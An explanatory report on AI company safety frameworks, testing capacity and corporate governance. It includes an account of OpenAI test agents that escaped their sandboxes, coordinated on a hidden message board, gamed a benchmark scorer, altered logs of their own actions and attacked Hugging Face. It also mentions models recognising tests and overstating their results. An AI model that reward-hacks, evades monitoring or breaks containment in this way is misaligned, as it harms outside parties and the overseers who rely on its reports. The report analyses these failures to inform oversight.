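Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, think the frameworks have a more basic fault. They believe a framework should estimate the total risk a company imposes on society and require the company to stop the work if that risk exceeds the benefits. They reviewed five frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* and found that none did this. They were not writing on behalf of the institute.

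They argue that mature industries assume they have probably missed something. Oil companies distinguish documented risks from unexpected ones, and investigate accidents and near misses so that they can document more of the unexpected ones. Nuclear plants have enough backup systems to survive several unprecedented failures at once. NASA often publishes numerical estimates of the chance of disaster and the level of risk at which it would stop.

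AI companies list the dangers they can foresee and test for each one. A test can show that a model has an ability, but failing to find the ability doesn't show that it's absent. Suppose a model has ten dangerous abilities, and the company's tests have a 95% chance of catching each one. If the tests are independent, the chance of missing at least one ability is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The tests could do much worse if the model deliberately hid what it can do.

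Anthropic's treatment of persuasion illustrates the problem. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic said that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but that it didn't understand the danger well enough to include it in its commitments. The same policy required a compelling case that no threat outside its tests posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues argue that poor understanding of a danger calls for more caution, and that Anthropic could leave persuasion out only if it could show that the risk was small.

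One objection is that a precise figure could give false confidence, since nuclear engineers have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable data on models that escape human control. Collman and colleagues answer that an estimate should include its uncertainty, and that even a guess gives critics something to dispute.

When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", readers couldn't tell whether that meant a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand, or from one in a hundred to one in twenty.

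Collman and colleagues also suspect that companies avoid publishing numbers because honest ones would alarm investors and governments. That is a guess about motives, and a company may not know what number to give. Their review is dated, since it covers versions of the frameworks from March 2025 or earlier. Anthropic's newer risk reports list ways the company's arguments could be wrong, but still don't estimate the total risk.

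### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, and of lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

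The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce AI risk, organised the statement. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the center says it "joined" a coalition, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in its newsletter, *AISN #86*, that it led the effort and that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. The share sale still raised more than $81 billion and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

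The signatories want very different things. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, names Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster technological progress under the name Beff Jezos. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, and Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, also signed. So their agreement about Anthropic doesn't mean they agree on what should replace company judgement.

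Anthropic had answered a similar accusation in September, when a departing researcher said the company was "gambling with our lives". A spokesperson said Anthropic had always been open about the risks and had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). Anthropic also pointed out that it was the first developer to publish a framework for catastrophic risks (The Next Web, *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*).

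Both sets of graders support Anthropic's claim to be ahead of its rivals. But a company with a C+ can lead its industry and still be unsafe. The critics single out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company, and they don't claim in their statement that its rivals are safer.

The statement's weakest charge is that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its safety pledges. Anthropic announced the biggest change, the end of its promise to pause, and defended it at length. Stelling and colleagues cite this as an example of explaining a revision openly, in contrast to the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

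An earlier change got less attention. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could afford to pause. Collman and colleagues note that no other company had made such a promise, and that Anthropic had removed it by March 2025. Anthropic now has public shareholders and enormous spending commitments, so a long pause would cost it far more than in 2023.

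## Are testing and safeguards keeping up with AI capability?

A company can keep every promise in its safety framework and still release a dangerous model if its tests miss the danger or its safeguards don't work. How far people can rely on companies' judgement therefore depends partly on whether testing and safeguards improve as fast as the models do.

Safety and capability have no common unit, so nobody can subtract one from the other. A model's score on a programming test may rise from 40% to 80%, but that doesn't tell the developer how much more monitoring it needs. Rates are easier to compare. Suppose ability on some measure doubles every D months, and a developer takes T months to finish a piece of safety work, such as testing a model, revising a framework or building a safeguard. While that work goes on, the newest models improve by a factor of:

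2^(T/D)

If ability doubles every four months, a test that takes eight months to design will be ready when models are four times as capable as they were at the start.

A large factor is a problem only if the finished work doesn't suit the newer models. A test result describes one model and goes out of date with the next. Better protection against theft may take longer to build, but it can guard several generations of models.

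By this standard, testing fell behind in 2026, and OpenAI's models hacked another company during a test. The evidence on safeguards for publicly available models is more mixed.

### Pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen before:

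loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. A model that always gave it a probability of ¼ would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) of 4, the same as if it were guessing at random among four tokens.

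In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 in predicting the same sample of the company's own code. He wants developers to adopt loss as a shared measure for safety standards, and thought this mattered more than giving competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. Two days later, METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If these figures use natural logarithms, perplexity was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%.

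That doesn't mean models are getting better at useful work seven times as fast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models had roughly the same loss but different capability scores, 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which rewards a model for good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss doesn't measure that stage.

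Two broad indexes of capability show no matching break. METR has hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The acceleration may also have a mundane cause. In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and benefited from two years of research at once. The data fit this fairly well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. If gw is right, the fall in loss may slow once OpenAI has used up the accumulated research. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. He doubts it,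 but OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

METR's estimate for Anthropic is probably a more useful measure of overall progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR thinks capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI's own work on AI research.

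Measured progress also depends on what the test allows. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures accelerated around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth, which gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. Recent training hasn't focused on working under such limits.

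### Research efficiency

*TasteVal* measures how well AI models choose and interpret experiments in AI research, an ability that could speed up all the others. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) wrote eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, and kept them secret so that no model could learn them in advance. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared 20 AI models with the best expert attempt.

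The person or model under test only designs experiments and draws conclusions. A separate AI programmer, the same one for everybody, writes the code and runs it, so the results depend less on programming skill. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. The main measure is efficiency relative to the best expert:

efficiency = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time, to reach the same score

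If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's efficiency is 2. GPT-4, from 2023, had an efficiency of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The efficiency of the best models doubled about every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since then (interval 1.7 to 5 months).

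Improvement in the models' final results hasn't accelerated. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared each attempt's final result, regardless of speed, and this score has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. So recent models reach the experts' results much sooner than before, but they surpass them by much less than the efficiency figures might suggest.

The table applies both rates to the time that passes after a developer tests a model.

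| Time since the test | Growth in research efficiency | Growth in final score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 times | 1.05 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 1.15 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 1.33 times |
| 12 months | 16 times | 1.77 times |

Anthropic's risk reports come three to six months apart. Measured by research efficiency, the system in each report would be two to four times less capable than the one in the next. This estimate is very uncertain, and over six months the factor could be anywhere from 2.3 to nearly 12. Measured by final score, the older system would be only about 13% to 25% behind. Anthropic also analyses a significantly more capable model when it releases one, which narrows the gap for public models.

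Which rate matters depends on the danger. A company with a fixed number of chips gets more research done with a more efficient model, so efficiency is the better guide to how soon AI could speed up its own development. Someone who wants help with a weapon presumably cares more about whether the model can do the job at all, which is closer to what final results measure. TasteVal doesn't test weapons or hacking, so neither rate applies directly to misuse.

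### Less time, higher costs

Outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that some companies now give them days instead of weeks to study a new model before release. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, testers often share a single connection with a usage cap, so they can't run large or thorough tests even in the time they have. Short tests are especially likely to miss a dangerous ability because testers may need many attempts to learn how to get the best performance from a new model.

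Tests also get more expensive as models improve. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked to build a harder hacking test that uses serious, unpublished software flaws. He says that to do this responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran the test. One frontier company told him not to worry, because its model could search the open internet for new flaws. That would be cheaper, but it would expose other people's systems to the model being tested.

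METR has a similar problem with its best-known measure, the time horizon. METR gives models tasks that people have also done, then estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. In recent years this length has doubled about every four months, so a test that needed 8-hour tasks would need 64-hour tasks a year later. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used to value their experts' time, one person's attempt at a task would then cost about $7,600, up from about $950.

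METR (2026) had 31 tasks of at least eight hours in its January set, but had measured how long people took on only five. The top of its range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate, down from 4.4 times with the previous set. METR has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still say in its November update that the abilities that matter for AI research are increasingly hard to measure. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, because its capacity is limited, it may measure a model some time after release or not at all.

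More money wouldn't solve every problem, because models increasingly recognise tests. In work that METR's *Notes* summarises, three researchers had AI agents investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because a setting looks fake or a task looks like bait. Good behaviour is weak evidence of safety if the model recognises the test. Models are also becoming harder to monitor, because they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

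Companies largely control how much time and access testers get. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on companies' "good side" because access is voluntary, and he thinks this leads to short testing windows and poor access. Permanent access might help, but it wouldn't make the tests cheaper. Developers also publish few results on safety benchmarks, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 index.

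Developers can revise their safety frameworks quickly, as Anthropic did four times between April and July 2026. They take longer to produce the evidence that a revised rule requires, and longest to build safeguards that depend on new science.

Interpretability is the clearest example. If developers could read a model's aims from its internal workings, they would depend much less on its behaviour in tests. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the company's tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, so his team turned to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. At the recent rate, research efficiency would grow 64-fold in that time and final scores about 2.3-fold. That rate may well not last that long, but the team still has to design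 its tools for models that don't exist yet.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI later released, and an unreleased research prototype, which led the subsequent attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some of them could reason for far longer than OpenAI's public products allow, and that the models ran without the kind of safeguards it puts on public models. Removing some safeguards makes sense in such a test, because a filter that blocked hacking would also hide how well the model could hack. But the tester then depends almost entirely on containment and monitoring.

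Both failed. Many copies of the models ran at once as agents, each in a sandbox meant to keep it away from other systems. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, according to Greenblatt (2026), chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research. They spent most of their effort on getting the automatic scorer to accept the cheating as genuine work, and some tried to alter the records of their own actions. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although news stories often described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test.

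No human told the agents to do this, and nobody has found evidence that they wanted to harm Hugging Face. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a very long time to work on a task that might be impossible. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% came from the hardest 22% of the benchmark. Training rewards a model for succeeding, and a model that can't succeed honestly may find another way to get the reward. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the cases it has seen, but some still slip through as models and training tasks become more complex.

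The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring didn't alert the researchers running the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attackers had affected OpenAI's data. An internal OpenAI tool flagged unusual activity on 19 July, eleven days after the main attack began. On 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly a day later.

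The agents found a cheat and organised within hours, but OpenAI took more than a week to notice. A framework that calls for a new report every few months can't close that gap. Only monitoring that works within minutes or hours could have stopped the attack.

OpenAI has since isolated its test environments more strictly and restricted their internet access further. It monitors the agents' written reasoning, tools and actions more closely, and says it can stop an unsafe test sooner. In a statement to the Washington Examiner (*Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026), OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

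### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and Greenblatt to investigate the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned in a total of six days at OpenAI. The company gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and let them talk to staff. They noted any material OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions. METR called this arrangement an excellent precedent. It had much less freedom at Anthropic in October, when the company redacted most of the best evidence.

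But OpenAI decided what the investigation would cover. Greenblatt describes 7 to 13 July as the period that OpenAI "defined as in-scope". The online version of the report gives a longer period, from 26 June, but Wijk and colleagues concentrated on that one week. The activity that led to the attack had begun in May, and a week after the period ended, OpenAI discovered that it was responsible.

The investigators could therefore establish independently what the agents did at the height of the attack, and why. But outsiders depend mainly on OpenAI's own 37-page report to learn how unauthorised communication grew during training and why nobody stopped it. They need that information to assess how well the company's safeguards and judgement worked. OpenAI also hasn't published the exact instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders can't check whether different wording would have made cheating less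 likely.

### Better security, or a harder problem?

The attack can be read as an ordinary security failure that OpenAI could have prevented by making better use of the means it already had. Stricter isolation would have kept the agents off the internet, and an engineer who saw the message board would have known that something was wrong. OpenAI admits that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

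That explanation is hard to extend to the whole industry, because Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents within about a month. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the researchers who studied the attack doubt better security controls alone will prevent more attacks as agents improve. Chan explains that earlier tests, tighter sandboxes and monitoring would all help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

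Both explanations could be true. Better practice would probably have prevented this attack, but it may not contain a much more capable model. If poor practice was the only cause, OpenAI could fix it and keep testing stronger models at the same pace. If containment gets harder with each generation, a developer would need to show that a new sandbox works before putting a stronger model into it.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the barrier that matters, because a clever misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. This is difficult to dispute after what happened to Hugging Face in July, which a test a week before launch would have come too late to prevent. His argument weakens the case for doing most outside testing shortly before release.

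### What models still can't do

Some evidence suggests the gap is smaller than the fastest growth rates imply. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so they weren't really inventing it.

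TasteVal provides similar evidence. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions models submitted. Many were new combinations of known methods, and some changed a known method substantially, but none contained a component that was new to the literature. About 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient attempts didn't contain one either. The experts' submissions also contained none, so this result doesn't distinguish models from people on these tasks.

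Real research is also messier than a benchmark. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from chance. In March 2026, METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

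All this makes an imminent runaway in AI research less likely than a three-month doubling time suggests. It is less reassuring about misuse or containment, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need to invent a new field of science. One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which did poorly on Epoch AI's task.

The best evidence against an immediate biological danger is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They gave 153 novices a core set of tasks in a real laboratory, and help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed them.

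The trial doesn't rule out a modest effect, however, and much stronger models were already in use when the results came out. Developers would have to release models much less often to run a trial this long before every release.

### Safeguards that have improved

Developers have also made progress on some safeguards. Anthropic's automated system for finding ways past its biological-weapons filters outperforms human attackers. Anthropic now also runs monitors on its products that are based on methods for translating a model's internal activity into text, though these methods can't yet serve as the main defence. METR has built a monitor that checks an agent's actions one at a time and can block them, and has published the remaining gaps in the evidence that it works.

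Careful test design seems to help too. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor look for cheating in every TasteVal attempt, and checked by hand whatever it flagged. They found no cheating in the final submissions of four of the strongest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They partly credit instructions and test environments designed to discourage it. The same kind of model may therefore behave well in one test and badly in another. TasteVal's tasks always allowed some progress, while some of ExploitGym's may have been impossible, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models have stopped cheating.

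AI could in principle speed up safety work as much as it speeds up capability research, but so far it helps most with tasks where a computer can check the answer. These tasks include much of programming and mathematics, and they are easy to train for with reinforcement learning. Models are weaker at tasks that require judgement, such as designing a good safety test. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

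Anthropic has measured something similar with TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. A model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree about 77% of the time.

If that difference persists, AI will speed up capability research more than the safety research that has to keep pace with it. Anthropic could automate its search for ways past a filter because each attempt either gets through or doesn't, but nobody has an equally clear check for whether a model is hiding what it can do.

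## Can boards, trusts and employees restrain a company from within?

When safety tests are inconclusive, the person who decides whether to release the model is usually the chief executive, who also has to raise money and keep up with rivals. A board, a trust or the staff can act as a restraint only if they can stop a release or remove the chief executive.

| Company | Who decides on a release | Who else could stop it | Who could remove the chief executive |
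|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board | The board, where a trust fills four of seven seats and the founders fill three |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a designated alternative | A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation | The board, whose members the foundation appoints and removes |
| Google DeepMind | Executives at DeepMind and its parent, Alphabet | Unclear below Alphabet's board | Alphabet, where two founders hold most of the votes |
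| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg and his managers | The board, in theory | The board, but Zuckerberg could then replace the directors |
| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk and his managers | SpaceX's board, in theory | SpaceX's board, but Musk controls most of the votes |

### What a public benefit corporation allows

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

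Directors can therefore give up profit for safety. Anthropic's outside lawyers explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the form lets a board pursue all three aims at once. If the board delayed a model for six months and lost billions of dollars in sales, shareholders would struggle to win a lawsuit over it.

But the law doesn't tell directors how much weight to give each interest. A board that carefully considered a model's dangers and released it anyway would probably have done its duty. The people at risk can't enforce that duty unless they own shares, because Delaware lets only shareholders sue over how directors balance these interests. To sue, a shareholder must own 2% of the company or, if it is listed, 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, 2% would cost $30 billion,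 so the listing made far more investors eligible to sue.

A company can also give up its status as a benefit corporation. xAI began as one in Nevada in 2023 and dropped the status the following year.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the benefit-corporation form doesn't make directors answerable to the public, and it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help fill that gap. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It owns one special Class T share, which pays no money but lets the trust elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

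The trust has no general power to cancel a launch. If the chief executive insisted on releasing a model that the trustees thought dangerous, they could replace directors, and the new board could then overrule or dismiss him, but that could take much longer than the launch. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can also block important decisions, which may be quicker. But Anthropic hasn't published the trust agreement, so outsiders can't tell how far this power extends.

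The trustees also need to know when something is wrong. At least two of the four current trustees have demanding jobs elsewhere, and they depend heavily on Anthropic for information. Anthropic has had to brief the trust regularly since it revised its safety policy in April 2026. The trust's new say over outside reviews of risk reports also helps, but Anthropic still proposes the reviewer, and the review can't stop a release.

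The trust may also lack the expertise to use these powers well. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat is empty. Anthropic intends the trust to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four is known mainly for AI safety work. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

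### Who gets the deciding seat

The trust chooses four of the board's seven directors, which would normally give it control, but it has a free choice of only three, the same number as the founders. When it chooses the fourth, "designated" director, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the choice and put it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report.

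One of those founders sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq, the exchange where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that a single shareholder or group controls. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that Anthropic used the exemption to appoint Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, to the committee. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

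In October 2026, directors elected by the trust didn't hold a majority on the board because one of the trust's four seats was empty. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) points out that the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force. The trustees could have gained a majority by filling the empty seat.

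Trustees can make mistakes too, which is one reason to limit a trust's power. Fortune (2026) compares AI companies' guardians with the independent board that Unilever accepted when it bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. After that board stopped sales in Israeli-occupied territory, seven American states sold almost $1 billion of pension investments in protest. The law professor Jesse Fried objects that the directors could do what they liked, whatever the damage to Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed". Anthropic's trustees choose their successors, so the same objection would apply to them if nobody could overrule them.

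Before the listing, AI Lab Watch, a website that followed companies' safety practices, had the opposite worry, that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. It also said Anthropic hadn't shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. loops found no clause in the October charter that let shareholders override the trust, but suspects the unpublished trust agreement contains one.

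### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The listing gave the company's seven founders a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the founders had no extra votes before this, and that Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company.

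Previously, holders of common shares elected two directors, and large investors with preferred shares elected a third. The founders' Class F share now decides all three seats. According to Lichtenberg's figures, each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, and a charitable fund's 847 million shares make up about 5% of Anthropic, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The founders together therefore own about 10% of the company but control just over half of the votes. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which wouldn't reduce their voting power.

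If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Anthropic's directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders would need longer to replace them.

Anthropic warns in its filing that, under this arrangement, public shareholders generally can't affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote". They can't force the company to release models faster, or to slow down if they think it reckless.

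Investors can still sell their shares, and a lower share price would reduce the value of employees' pay and make it harder for Anthropic to finance its spending commitments. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down in its filing both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By his reading, the company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better successors. A cautious board would then face a hard choice, because slowing this work would also slow the business plan.

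So far the listing hasn't prevented restraint. Eleven days after trading began, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the commercial company but can appoint and remove all of its directors. This structure dates from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee charities and could have challenged the change, so OpenAI negotiated conditions with them.

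*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the California agreement lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee require changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The conditions also require the commercial company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security questions. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could also weigh profit. Because the conditions come from agreements with public officials, OpenAI can't quietly rewrite them as it could a safety framework.

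Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the public better than earlier plans, which would have left the nonprofit mainly to hand out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and Aprill thinks "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation's own stake also gains $26 billion, at least on paper, for every $100 billion added to OpenAI's value.

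Two members of the OpenAI foundation's board have no vote on the company's commercial board. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, has no seat on it. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher and one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board as an observer. OpenAI's foundation therefore now appears to have more expertise in AI safety than Anthropic's trust.

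For an ordinary release, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Sam Altman or a designated alternative then decides. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the group. The foundation's committee could in principle correct a bad override, but only if it heard about the disagreement in time. Power over releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test. To prevent it, the committee would have had to demand better containment beforehand.

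### The dismissal that failed

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the legal right to do this, and investors had no vote. But nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune, and investors pressed for Altman's return. He was back within four days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

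The crisis is an imperfect test of whether a board can stop a dangerous release. Fortune reports that safety concerns were part of the reason for the dismissal, but Stokel-Walker cites an independent review that attributed it to a breakdown in trust. The directors also gave staff and investors little explanation. A board that could point to a frightening test result might have won more support.

Even so, the episode exposed a weakness that new legal documents can't remove. If most of the staff would follow a dismissed chief executive to a rival, the board can keep the company's name and computers but lose the ability to build its models. The rival would gain those employees and might have fewer restraints. OpenAI's foundation would face the same problem today. Anthropic has in effect made employees' power over the board partly official by letting them vote on the deciding board seat.

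### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google DeepMind has no independent trust or foundation above it. Google bought the laboratory in 2014, and DeepMind's managers later spent years seeking more autonomy without getting it. It is now part of Alphabet, an ordinary company whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes through special shares. DeepMind's researchers may well persuade its executives to delay a release, but the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body could halt one independently of those executives.

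Internal restraints are clearly weaker at Meta. Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive and has super-voting shares, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes. In 2025 those shares gave him about 61% of the votes. If Meta's directors dismissed him over a release, he could elect new ones who would reinstate him. Musk is in a similar position at SpaceX, which now owns xAI (PitchBook, 2026), and xAI has no separate shareholders who could restrain him.

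A controlling founder can also slow development without fear of investors. Zuckerberg or Musk could delay a model for a year, and shareholders could do little except sell their shares. But the public's protection then depends on one person's judgement, which no one else has a practical way to correct.

### Employees

Employees can sometimes restrain a company when its directors can't, because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of experienced researchers. The best-known success came in 2018, when thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also gradually moved away from earlier bans on military use. Employees may therefore have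 to keep up the pressure for years to preserve what they win.

Employees don't necessarily want more caution than their managers do. Many signed the July 2026 petition on pacing, but in November 2023 OpenAI's staff used their strongest threat, mass resignation, to bring back the chief executive. They also had money at stake, because they would soon be able to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

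Employees' shares tie their savings to the company's growth. Suppose a researcher has $5 million of shares, and delaying a release would cut the share price by 10%. The delay would cost her $500,000, while her personal benefit from the lower risk of catastrophe might seem tiny. She may still support it, and many people join these companies because they worry about AI. But someone with most of their wealth in one company has a strong incentive to believe its plans are safe.

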